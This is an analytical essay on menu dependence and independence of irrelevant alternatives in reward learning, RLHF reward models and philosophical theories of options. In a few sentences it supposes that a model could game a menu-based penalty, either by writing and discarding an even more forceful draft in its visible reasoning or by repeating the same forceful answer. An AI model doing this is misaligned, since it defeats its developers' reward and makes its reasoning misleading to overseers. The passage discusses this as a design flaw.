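Standard reward learning sets v(x) = exp(r(x)), where r(x) is an outcome reward. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Dividing the probability of x by the probability of y cancels the sum and leaves

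odds of x over y = exp(r(x) − r(y))

M doesn't appear in this expression, so the odds are the same on every menu that contains both options.

The model also restricts pairwise choices, because differences in reward add and so the odds multiply. If judges prefer x to y by three to one and y to z by two to one, the model must predict that they prefer x to z by six to one.

### Adding a near-copy

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give an example with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. A Luce model with equal rewards gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of 1/2 each. Adding "feline" with the same reward gives each guess a probability of 1/3, so the probability of "dog" falls although nobody likes dogs any less.

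In reality, the dog lovers would still choose "dog" and the cat lovers would split between the other two, for shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The odds of "dog" over "cat" would rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this type of objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and transport researchers know it as the red bus/blue bus problem. If people choose at random between options they like equally, an outcome reward fits each person in the example, and only the totals across people violate IIA.

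*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) turns the example into a requirement that reward learning should satisfy. Adding near-copies of existing alternatives should not significantly change the fitted reward. This is stricter than the corresponding condition on voting rules, which concerns only the winner. The paper shows that the reward-learning algorithm it analyses doesn't meet the requirement.

### Four responses instead of two

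Developers usually train chatbots on a reward fitted to people's choices between responses to the same prompt, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People usually choose between two responses, but sometimes there are more, as when a customer-service worker picks one of several replies that software suggests.

Xu and colleagues show that offering three responses instead of two can reverse the ranking in the fitted reward. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of response, 40 per cent prefer another, and every query offers two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. People who prefer the popular kind split evenly between its two responses, so the three responses receive 30, 30 and 40 per cent of choices. A Luce reward fitted to these choices puts the less popular kind ahead by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. If each query offered one response of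 each kind, choices would split 60 to 40, and the reward would correctly put the popular kind ahead by about 0.41.

With three or more responses per query, the reversal happens if the popular kind's share of the choices is smaller than its average share of the responses, counting only mixed queries, which include both kinds. A chatbot that favours the popular kind makes this more likely, because it also generates the responses. If it produces the popular kind 80 per cent of the time, mixed queries with four responses contain 66 per cent popular responses on average, so the reversal happens even if people choose the popular kind 60 per cent of the time. In mixed queries with two responses, the popular kind's share of the responses is always 50 per cent, so the majority's preference prevails.

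Xu and colleagues tested this using responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 gave more information. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges, looking for a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent of the time. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70 per cent of the time, whether the options were one response from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

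A reward model trained on 800 queries with two responses each picked the preferred response in about 70 per cent of test pairs. Another, trained on 800 queries with four responses each, was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher. When three GPT-4 responses share 70 per cent of the choices, each gets about 23 per cent, less than the 30 per cent for the single GPT-3.5 response. The published results cover only one prompt and simulated judges, although Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results.

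One proposal is to convert each choice from a longer menu into several pairwise choices, though its proposers warn that this may have flaws of its own. In the 60–40 example, counting the chosen response as beating each of the others doesn't change the result. Over 100 queries, the popular kind beats the less popular kind 60 times. The less popular kind is chosen only 40 times, but each choice counts as a win over two popular responses, for a total of 80 wins. The learned reward therefore still favors the less popular kind by 0.29, the natural log of 80/60. Asking people about separate pairs avoids the problem.

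Irrelevant alternatives affect some algorithms even when they learn from pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning is meant to make a chatbot produce each kind of response as often as people prefer it, and it uses the logarithm of a response's probability as the reward. A 60–40 preference then makes each response of the popular kind 1.5 times as probable as each response of the other kind. With 10 possible responses of the popular kind and 100 of the other, the popular kind makes up only 15/(15 + 100), or 13 per cent, of the output. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

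### Dependence on the alternatives people compared

A reward fitted to pairs can also depend on which pairs people compared. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, start with five people, of whom two prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red. They then add green without changing anyone's preference between red and blue:

- Two people rank red first, then green, then blue.
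- Three people rank blue first, then red, then green.

Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, was trained to name a favourite colour using 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. After standard RLHF, the model nearly always answered blue when the training data contained only red and blue, but red when the data also included green.

Comparisons with green raise red's estimated reward relative to blue's, because all five people prefer red to green but only three prefer blue to green. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, although only 40 per cent do.

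In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result that Bradley-Terry reward learning ranks options by their Borda count, a voting score based on rank. In a ranking of three colours, first place earns two points and second place one, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the equivalent for RLHF, where a response scores highly if people tend to prefer it to one drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. The match with Borda count is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

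The distribution of candidates can therefore determine which option scores highest. If developers draw the colours independently, red scores higher than blue when green makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and lower when it makes up less. For a language model, the candidates are whichever responses its developers happened to sample.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the switch from blue to red a violation of IIA, but they mean a third condition with that name, from voting theory. It requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two. It's hard to see why the choice between red and blue should depend on how often someone sampled green. One could still defend red as a compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second and two people rank blue last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the Borda count favours such broad acceptability.

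Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose instead training the model towards a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats by average majority margin. If one option beats each of the others by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. A model trained this way answered blue whether or not the data included green.

### Menu dependence in AI models

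AI models that see a list of options can violate IIA in their own choices. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. The tasks were to identify what a customer wanted or the topic of a news item, so each text had a correct label.

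For each text, the study measured the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong label before and after adding a third option. It ran every option set twice to separate systematic shifts from the variation between identical calls. On the two main datasets, the typical systematic shift was 0.20 to 0.52 nats, depending on the option added, compared with a variation between runs of 0.15 to 0.17 nats. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so a shift of 0.20 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2, and a shift of 0.52 by about 1.7. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats.

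Adding an option that resembled the wrong label took probability from that label and moved the odds towards the correct one by 0.10 nats on average. The largest shifts came from adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. Rajput and colleagues used these paraphrases to compare two theories. Under Luce's model, a paraphrase takes probability from every option in proportion to that option's share. Under elimination by aspects, a 1972 theory by the psychologist Amos Tversky, people repeatedly pick a feature and rule out the options that lack it. A paraphrase has the same features as the original, so it should take half of the original's share and nothing from the correct label.

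| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev before adding the paraphrase | 0.66 | 0.34 | not offered |
| Luce's prediction | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Prediction of elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Jev after adding the paraphrase | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Jev left the correct label's probability almost unchanged, as Tversky's theory predicts, but it gave the wrong label's paraphrase only a third of the two wordings' combined probability, instead of half.

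The shifts grew with the length of the list. When the list was padded with unrelated options, the typical shift was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. A shift of 1 nat could move a probability of 0.70 to as low as 0.46 or as high as 0.86, so a threshold tuned on one list may not work on another. The effect on Jev's top choice was much smaller. On the banking questions, adding one option that wasn't a paraphrase changed it in 5 to 6 per cent of cases.

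To reduce these shifts, Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option. The shifts fell below 0.02 nats, but choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than showing Jev the whole list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the full list. Jev seems to use the other options to identify the best fit, so asking about each one separately also removes useful information.

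Other models show similar effects. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open model by adding options one at a time. The odds moved towards the correct label, as they did when Rajput and colleagues added an option resembling the wrong one. However, *Rigel-Ladon* didn't control how similar the added options were. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the effect with a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the answer "not at all important", which the model hardly ever chose, might lower the share of "very important" answers from 84 to 75 per cent and raise the share of "not very important" answers from 7 to 15.

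Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between two investment portfolios, then added a third with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. Their index of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is 1 if the odds between the first two don't change, and it falls towards 0 as the shift grows. The models' averages ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, roughly equivalent to log-odds shifts of 0.16 and 2.7 nats. The models mostly kept the same ranking of the portfolios, but the strength of their preferences changed. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to an option's position on the list partly causes this. The two aren't closely linked, though, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.802 despite an extreme position bias.

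These effects differ from framing effects, in which the menu stays the same. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) offered twelve models the same two products with different descriptions of the shopping trip. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product if the description suggested pleasure rather than practicality. A reward that depended only on the option and the menu couldn't reproduce this.

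### Menu dependence in human valuations

People's valuations can depend on the menu even when the options have fixed values. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* reports eight experiments with 500 participants in total. In the main design, participants learned what symbols were worth by choosing repeatedly within fixed groups of two or three. Average values ranged from 14 to 50 points in some groups and from 14 to 86 in others. Participants then chose between symbols from different groups.

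A symbol worth 50 was the best in a narrow group and the middle one in a wide group of three. Participants chose it less often, and rated it lower, if they had learned about it in the wide group. The researchers explain this by range normalisation, in which people record how far an outcome lies between the worst and the best available:

recorded value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This formula gives 1 for the symbol in the narrow group and 0.5 for the one in the wide group. Participants valued the symbol in the wide group even lower than the formula predicts, close to the worst symbol in the group, unless they had often been forced to choose it. The results contradicted a rival theory that people divide each value by the total on offer, because values didn't fall when a group had three symbols instead of two.

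If people who rate AI responses do the same, they may overvalue a mediocre response that they first saw among poor ones. The bias would then persist when they later compared that response with others, as it did when participants chose between symbols from different groups.

### Telling errors from norms

Differences between identical calls to Jev are noise and average out over many calls, but the shifts from added options don't, so they are a bias. They are also errors, because a customer's question has the same correct label whichever other labels are on the list. Likewise, adding a portfolio that is worse than two others gives no reason to change how strongly one prefers the first of those two to the second, and 50 points are worth the same to a participant in either group. In the pet and colour examples, the choice can depend on the other options without anyone making an error, because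 the dependence comes from combining people's fixed rankings.

So none of these studies measures a norm. The RLHF work by Xu and colleagues and by Maura-Rivero and colleagues is indirectly relevant, because a reward fitted in the same way has the same limits when judges do follow a norm. Suppose judges follow the room norm nine times in ten, and the data contain equal numbers of each two-room comparison. They prefer small to medium, medium to large and small to large, each by nine to one. The best-fitting reward gives these comparisons odds of about five to one, five to one and 26 to one. It predicts that judges offered all three rooms would choose the small one 81 per cent of the time, but they would actually choose the medium one 90 per cent of the time.

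Adding choices from the three-room menu only moves the error to another menu. If all four menus are equally common and the judges' lapses on the three-room menu are split evenly, the best fit gives medium a slightly higher reward than small. An assistant trained on this reward books correctly when all three rooms are available, but it now takes the medium room from {small, medium}, which breaks the norm.

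Repairs that enforce independence from the menu would also remove norms that depend on the menu. A model that scores each room with a separate yes/no question, without the other rooms as input, has to give the medium room the same score on every list. Robustness to clones conflicts with Sen's last apple example, because taking an apple is polite only when a second one, an exact clone of the first, is also there. Reward models that read all the candidates together could represent both norms, but they could also learn biases like Jev's.

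A test for a norm would compare added options that should change the choice under the norm with ones that shouldn't. Starting from {small, medium}, adding a large room should make the assistant switch from small to medium. Adding a room even smaller than the small one should leave its choice unchanged, because medium is still the largest. Suppose an assistant follows the norm nine times in ten, and its lapses on the three-room menu are split evenly between the other two rooms. Adding the large room then shifts the odds between small and medium by about 5 nats, roughly ten times the largest average shift from one added option in the main Jev tests. A model with only a general sensitivity to longer lists wouldn't be expected to respond so differently to the two additions.

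## Reward models that read all the candidates together

A pointwise reward model scores each response separately, so it can't represent the room norm. A set-aware reward model receives all the candidates at once, so each score can depend on the other candidates. It can learn from data how the menu affects the scores, so a designer doesn't have to write features such as "largest of several" by hand. Researchers who study choice built such models for options with a few measurable features, and developers now build them for whole texts.

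### A term for every pair of options

*Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes three well-documented ways that people's choices shift with the menu. The similarity effect appeared in the pet example, where "cat" lost choices to "feline". Under the attraction effect, adding an option slightly worse than B makes B more popular relative to A. Under the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes the one in the middle more popular. The room norm looks much like the compromise effect if we see only the choices, since adding the large room moves the booking from small to medium.

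One way to allow for such effects is to give each option a fixed value and a correction for every other option on the menu:

U(x, M) = v(x) + the average of c(x, y) over the other options y in M

Here c(x, y) is the amount by which the presence of y raises or lowers the utility of x. N options require N² numbers, made up of N fixed values and N(N − 1) corrections. Three rooms need 9 numbers and twenty need 400, while a full table of options and menus for twenty rooms would need more than ten million. Some of the N² numbers are redundant, because adding 1 to v(x) and subtracting 1 from every c(x, y) changes nothing on any menu with at least two options. The corrections alone would therefore be enough for those menus.

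This form can express the room norm with every fixed value set to zero. For each larger room on the menu, the small room gets a bonus of 1, the medium room 3 and the large room 7. When all three rooms are available, small averages 1, medium averages (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 and large gets 0, so the assistant books medium. From any pair, only the smaller room gets a bonus, so the assistant books that one. The same bonuses work when the hotel adds the suite. On {medium, large, suite} the scores are 3, 3.5 and 0, so the assistant books large. On {small, suite} they are 1 and 0, so it books small, where the fixed penalty of 2.5 led to the wrong choice.

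The form can't express everything, because each added option has to favour a over b by the same amount whatever else is on the menu. Pfannschmidt and colleagues prove this with seven options. On a menu of four, let k be the part of a's lead over b that comes from a and b alone, and let D(y) be the part that y adds. Suppose an agent chooses as follows:

1. It picks a from {a, b, c, x}, so k + D(c) + D(x) > 0.
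2. It picks a from {a, b, c, y}, so k + D(c) + D(y) > 0.
3. It picks b from {a, b, x, y}, so k + D(x) + D(y) < 0.

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the last gives k + 2D(c) > 0. Now suppose that two more options, x′ and y′, produce the opposite choices in the same three positions. The same steps then give k + 2D(c) < 0, which contradicts the first result. Corrections for pairs of other options would allow these six choices, but with twenty options they would add 3,420 numbers.

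### Evaluating first or summarising first

A table of corrections has no entries for a room that it has never included. Pfannschmidt and colleagues therefore compute the terms with neural networks, which take an option's features as input and so can score new options. They compare two designs:

- First evaluate, then aggregate (FETA). One network outputs v(x) from the features of x, and another outputs c(x, y) from the features of x and y. The model then averages the corrections as in the formula above.
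- First aggregate, then evaluate (FATE). One network converts each option into a list of numbers, and the model averages these lists into a summary of the whole menu. A second network scores each option from its own features and the summary.

Both designs give each option the same score regardless of the order in which the options are listed. FETA's computing time grows with the square of the number of options, while FATE's scoring time grows linearly.

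In principle, FATE can represent any choice function on finite menus, because the summary can identify the menu exactly. The proof assigns each option the logarithm of a different prime number. Since whole numbers factorise into primes in only one way, no two menus have the same average logarithm.

FATE was nevertheless harder to train than FETA on one task that depends heavily on the menu. The model sees ten handwritten digits and has to pick the only one that appears once. Both designs got more than 90 per cent right. On a simplified version, where each design had about 2,850 adjustable parameters, FETA reached 100 per cent within 100 rounds of training, while FATE stalled just above 60 per cent. FATE needed about twice as many parameters and up to 400 rounds to solve the task.

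Models that read the whole menu did much better than ordinary models on artificial tasks like this one, where the right answer depends on the set by definition. When a related task allowed several correct digits, the models that ignored the menu did no better than choosing every digit. The gains were small on records of real choices, including hotel searches and sushi preferences. Pfannschmidt and colleagues suggest that context effects may be weaker in such data, or that their models can't yet capture them fully.

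### Lists as labels and lists as input

A reward model can learn from long lists and still be pointwise. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five pictures of a simulated robot arm by its progress on a task. They fitted a reward to the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining item, each following Luce's formula. Their best configuration reached a mean success rate of 86 per cent. The fitted reward still implies IIA because it gives a picture the same score on every list.

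Generative reward models take several responses in one prompt and write their verdict as text. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) train one that reads a question and two responses, explains which response is better and ends with the label A or B. Training raises the probability of the correct explanation and label, given the question and both responses. They first trained a second model to write explanations, using about 40,500 examples that included them. That model supplied explanations for a million labelled pairs, and three further rounds each added half a million unlabelled pairs.

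With the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a base, GRAM-R2 scored 10.1 points higher on RM-Bench than an ordinary pointwise reward model and 6.9 points higher than an ordinary generative one. The ordinary generative model also reads both responses, so only about 3 of the 10 points came from switching to that design. The rest came from the extra training and the explanations.

A model that reads two responses at a time is limited to menus of two, so ranking four responses takes six comparisons, and these can conflict. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in 5 to 9 per cent of groups of four when leading language models acted as judges. The paper treats the cycles mainly as random errors. Its method looks for an order that agrees with as many comparisons as possible, drops the comparisons that contradict it, and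 scores each response by its wins minus its losses in the remaining comparisons.

This procedure can't recover the room norm. The norm's pairwise choices contain no cycle, because small beats both other rooms and medium beats large. The scores are therefore 2 for small, 0 for medium and −2 for large, so small comes first even when all three rooms are available and the norm requires medium.

DeepSeek's generalist reward model, DeepSeek-GRM (2025), can take more than two responses at once. It writes principles suited to the query, critiques the responses against them and scores each one. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning to write useful principles and accurate critiques, and designed it to improve when developers run it several times and combine the scores. DeepSeek calls the model pointwise because each response gets its own score, but when the prompt contains several responses,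 the principles and critiques can depend on all of them, which makes the model set-aware.

### Ranking four responses as one list

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, built a model that outputs only an order. Their Ranking Reward Model takes four responses as one list, and its training raises the probability of the labelled order. They produced the labels as follows:

- Correct responses rank above incorrect ones.
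- Among responses that are equally correct or incorrect, the scores of an existing pointwise reward model determine the order.
- If the pointwise model scored an incorrect response above a correct one, a stronger language model ranks the responses instead.

The version for mathematics and logic was trained on 25,000 examples. A separate version for writing was trained on ranked responses for 10,000 samples from an existing dataset.

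Niu and colleagues use the rankings in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of responses, and each response receives a reward s. GRPO then computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (s − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Usually s is a score. For tasks without a checkable answer, Niu and colleagues replace it with a number based on rank:

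s = (number of responses − rank) / (number of responses − 1)

This is the share of the other responses that a response outranks. The table shows both rewards for four responses with scores of 9, 6, 5 and 2. The last column shows the ordinary advantages if A scores 30 instead of 9.

| Response | Score | Advantage from scores | Rank-based reward | Advantage from ranks | Advantage from scores if A scores 30 |
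|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.40 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.72 |
| B | 6 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.45 | −0.42 |
| C | 5 | −0.20 | 0.33 | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| D | 2 | −1.40 | 0 | −1.34 | −0.78 |

GRPO subtracts the same mean from every score in the group and divides by the same positive number, which preserves the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If the gap between A and B is three times the gap between B and C before this step, it is still three times as large afterward. The rank-based reward makes the gaps between adjacent candidates equal, however far apart their scores were.

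Niu and colleagues discard the gaps between scores because they consider them unreliable. Bradley-Terry training puts no limit on scores, since widening the gap between a preferred response and a rejected one always fits the label slightly better. One extreme score can then distort the advantages of the whole group. When A's score rises to 30, B's advantage turns negative, so training discourages B although nothing about B has changed. The advantages computed from ranks stay the same.

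Discarding the gaps between scores is a drawback if the gaps carry real information. Suppose one way of answering scores 9 four times in ten and 2 otherwise, while another always scores 4. The first has the higher average, 4.8, but the second outranks it six times in ten. A reward based on scores therefore favours the first, while one based on ranks favours the second.

Both kinds of advantage depend on the rest of the group, but this isn't enough to express the room norm. If a pointwise model scores the medium room above the small one, the medium room has the higher advantage in every group that contains both, whether training uses the scores or the ranks obtained by sorting them. Adding a third room can change the size or sign of either advantage, but not their order. To reverse the order, the model that assigns the scores or ranks has to take the whole list into account.

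### Correct answers that rank low

For mathematics, where a program can check the answer, Niu and colleagues combine correctness with rank. A response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, plus a bonus:

0.1 × tanh(number of responses / rank − 1)

The tanh function keeps the bonus below 0.1, so a correct answer always gets a higher reward than an incorrect one. If all four responses in a group are correct, their rewards are about 1.100, 1.076, 1.032 and 1.000. Without the bonus, all four rewards would be 1, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. In one run that rewarded only correctness, fewer than 40 per cent of groups late in training contained both correct and incorrect answers.

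But the bonus can penalize correct answers. The advantages in the group of four correct answers are 1.23, 0.63, −0.51 and −1.35, so training would push down the last two because the others ranked higher. An answer can rank low just for being long, since the full method puts shorter correct answers ahead of much longer ones. Niu and colleagues worry that such penalties would discourage the model from producing correct answers, so if a correct answer's advantage is below −0.001, they raise it to −0.001. The last two answers then have almost no effect on training, while the first two still get a push upwards. Similarly, the method caps an incorrect answer's advantage at 0.001, even if it is the best of a bad group.

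### How much reading the list together adds

The full method outperformed ordinary GRPO, but only part of the gain came from reading the responses together. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, the version with the correctness bonus raised average accuracy from 53.4 to 55.4 per cent for a small model and from 62.9 to 65.9 per cent for a larger one. On two sets of logic puzzles, the averages rose from 12.5 to 24.8 per cent and from 54.3 to 64.8 per cent.

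Two comparisons separate the effects of the method's parts. On four mathematics benchmarks, ordinary GRPO averaged 36.3 per cent and the Ranking Reward Model averaged 38.0. A version that put correct answers first but otherwise ranked them at random averaged 37.5, so about 70 per cent of the gain required only knowing which answers were correct. With another base model, GRPO averaged 31.3 per cent, ranking by pointwise scores averaged 31.9, and the Ranking Reward Model averaged 32.1.

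The gain in writing was much larger. On WritingBench, where another language model grades the writing, training with the better of two pointwise reward models gave a score of 73.12. Converting that model's scores into ranks raised the result to 74.71, and using the Ranking Reward Model raised it to 81.33. The Ranking Reward Model and the pointwise model had different training data, so the difference between their results doesn't isolate the effect of reading the responses together. Reading four responses at once also took slightly less compute than scoring them separately, at 79.1 GPU hours per 100 training steps instead of 85.5.

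### Better estimates of quality or norms about the menu

The language-model papers aim to better estimate a quality that doesn't depend on the menu. Niu and colleagues want a training signal that doesn't vary with the scale of the scores, and they prove that the variance of their rank-based reward can't exceed 0.25. Liu and colleagues remove contradictions to recover a single ranking. DeepSeek wants accurate rewards for general queries. The limit on penalties for correct answers fits the same aim, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how good the others are.

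In the labels for the Ranking Reward Model, too, the order of two responses depends only on their correctness and their pointwise scores, except in the cases that the stronger language model ranks. Neither changes with the rest of the list, so a model that reproduced those labels perfectly would rank small and medium in the same order on every list. Seeing the other responses may make the model's comparisons more accurate, but training on these labels never rewards it for reversing a comparison when the list changes. Pfannschmidt and colleagues are the exception, since they set out to learn choices that depend on the menu.

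To learn the room norm, a set-aware model would need examples in which the same rooms appear on several separately labelled menus. Labellers who know the norm would have to see the whole menu and choose small from {small, medium} but medium from all three rooms. Pairs that include the large room also matter, because they help distinguish the norm from the compromise effect. The pair {medium, large} has no middle option, so a preference for the middle gives a person no reason to turn down the large room.

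Each label would also have to be kept with the menu it was given for. Katkuri and colleagues test a variant that splits each ranking into pairs, which is harmless if the options keep the same order on every menu. But splitting "medium, small, large" yields "medium over small", which contradicts the correct label for {small, medium}. Dividing a long menu causes a similar error. Niu and colleagues split menus of eight into two menus of four before merging the results, but the largest room on a menu of four may not be the largest of the eight.

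As in the test for a norm, some of the added rooms should leave the right choice unchanged. Unlike FETA and FATE, a language model reads the rooms in a particular order, so that order should vary across the examples. Some menus, perhaps all those with a suite, should stay out of training. If the model books the large room from {medium, large, suite} without having seen a suite in training, it has done more than memorise bookings.

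## What counts as the option set for a language model's response

A language model answering a user gets a prompt but no list of the answers it could give, whereas a booking assistant can take its menu from the hotel's list of free rooms. Anyone scoring the model's answer with a menu-conditioned reward r(x, M) therefore has to decide what M contains, and the same answer can follow a norm under one choice of M and break it under another.

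### Six candidate menus

| Candidate menu | Who can observe it | How paraphrases count | Does the verdict change with sample size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| every possible string | anyone can define it, but nobody can list it | separately | no |
| every possible next token | anyone who has the vocabulary | separately only if their next tokens differ | no |
| the responses sampled in training | the developer | separately, including exact repeats | yes |
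| the drafts the model considered | anyone who can read its reasoning, if the drafts are there | once for each draft | yes, with the number of drafts |
| the pair a rater saw | the rater and the developer | separately | no, but it changes with the pair |
| a short list of act types | anyone who accepts the list | once | no |

If every string of exactly 100 tokens counts as an option, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^100 = 10^500 options. Most are gibberish, and nobody could compare them all. In *Option Ranges*, Chappell similarly objects to moral theories that tell us to take the best option, because any range of options is indefinitely large and nobody can know which is best. The set of strings is also the same for every prompt. If the menu M never varies, the menu-conditioned reward r(x, M) depends on x alone, like an ordinary reward.

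The list of next tokens is short enough to score, but it too stays the same from step to step, unless the developer's settings exclude unlikely tokens. Norms also tend to concern whole sentences rather than single tokens. A response that starts with "You must" could become an order or continue "be tired after that flight".

Developers who use group-based training already sample several responses to each prompt, and these are easy to record. But the model writes each response without seeing the others. Developers also choose the number of responses for convenience. Niu and colleagues, for example, make it a multiple of the number that their ranking model processes at once.

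Drafts seem closer to what we ordinarily mean by the options someone considers. *Options as mentalia* (2026) argues that options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible. On this view, every menu is finite, and an option may be missing either because the agent cannot imagine it or because the agent imagines it and judges it infeasible. A model's written reasoning might show whether it drafted a milder reply and rejected it, or never drafted one. But the reasoning may leave out alternatives that affected the answer, and the model controls what goes into it. If the reward penalises sending the most forceful draft, the model can avoid the penalty by writing an even more forceful one and discarding it.

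The pair of responses a rater saw is on record, but two responses are too few to express some norms, such as avoiding the most forceful acceptable wording. When both responses are acceptable, following that norm means choosing the milder one. These choices all fit a fixed ranking from mildest to most forceful, just as the choices from the three two-room menus fit a ranking with the small room first. A reward fitted to them teaches the model to be as mild as possible, although the norm rules out only the most forceful wording.

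The option set could be a list of act types, such as "answer", "answer in part", "ask a question" and "refuse". This menu can vary usefully, since asking isn't an option if the user has left a job to run overnight. It can express a norm such as "don't refuse if you could answer in part", but not one about the wording of full answers, because it treats them all as one option.

### The forceful-wording test

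Suppose the booking assistant should follow the norm "do not use the most forceful wording when a milder one would do", and a user asks it about a non-refundable room for a trip that their employer hasn't approved yet. A response will do if it advises the user to wait. The developer samples eight responses, and a judge rates how forceful each one is from 1 to 5.

| | Response | Force | Would it do? |
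|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't book that room until your trip is approved. | 4 | yes |
| 2 | That room is the cheapest one available. | 1 | no |
| 3 | It might be worth waiting for approval. | 2 | yes |
| 4 | I'd wait for approval before booking. | 3 | yes |
| 5 | Non-refundable rooms usually cost less. | 1 | no |
| 6 | Perhaps wait until your trip is approved. | 2 | yes |
| 7 | I'd hold off until you have approval. | 3 | yes |
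| 8 | You may want to wait for approval. | 2 | yes |

Response 1 passes if the menu contains only the first two responses, because the other one, though milder, doesn't advise waiting. It fails if the menu contains all eight, because it is the most forceful and five milder responses would suffice.

A ninth sample could reverse the verdict again. If it were "Under no circumstances should you book that room before your trip is approved", with a force of 5, response 1 would no longer be the most forceful and would pass.

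So a larger sample can change the verdict in either direction. Suppose each of the other responses has a 20 per cent chance of being milder and good enough, and a 2 per cent chance of being more forceful than response 1. Response 1 fails if the sample contains at least one of the milder responses and none of the more forceful ones. In a sample of n responses, the probability of this is

0.98^(n−1) − 0.78^(n−1)

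| Sample size | Chance that response 1 fails |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 64 | 28% |
| 256 | 0.6% |

A larger sample makes response 1 almost certain to pass, because with enough samples a more forceful wording turns up for nearly any response. The larger sample therefore doesn't give a better estimate of the right verdict. The menu of all strings gives the same result, since it nearly always contains something more forceful.

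If another sample repeated response 1 word for word, the two would tie, and response 1 would pass under a rule against the *uniquely* most forceful wording, like the rule Baigent and Gaertner studied for the largest item. A model could then avoid the penalty by giving the same forceful answer every time.

### Philosophical theories of options

Philosophers have debated what an agent's options are because the advice to choose the best option is incomplete unless we know what the options are. *What Are Our Options?* points out that the best option depends on how broadly or narrowly we describe the options.

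In 2012, the philosopher Brian Hedden proposed that an agent's options are the decisions it is able to make at that moment. He wanted a theory of options to meet three constraints:

- The agent is able to do whatever counts as an option.
- The agent believes that it can do it.
- Agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) argues that an agent's options cannot both be limited to what it is able to do and depend only on its mental states. Any agent could have a duplicate in the same mental state who is about to be hit by a bus. The duplicate has no time to do anything, so it has no options. If options depended only on mental states, the original agent would have none either. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the world outside the agent's mind. Mullen (2018) stays closer to Hedden and holds that, in a typical case, your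 options are the decisions you are certain you can make.

A similar disagreement arises for language models. Suppose a filter blocks certain responses and the model has no information about the filter. On Koon's view, a blocked response isn't an option, even if the model drafted it. But a menu made up of the model's drafts would include it.

Koon also requires a theory of options to specify how finely they are divided. He divides them as finely as the agent's conscious control allows, down to individual muscles, and admits that this leads to a "dizzying proliferation" of options. The equivalent for a language model is a menu containing every possible string. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) discusses a marksman who can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. "Shoot at the target" is too coarse to single out what he does, but he couldn't describe the finer options. Schwarz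 holds that the options don't depend on what goes through the marksman's mind, which counts against defining a model's menu by its drafts.

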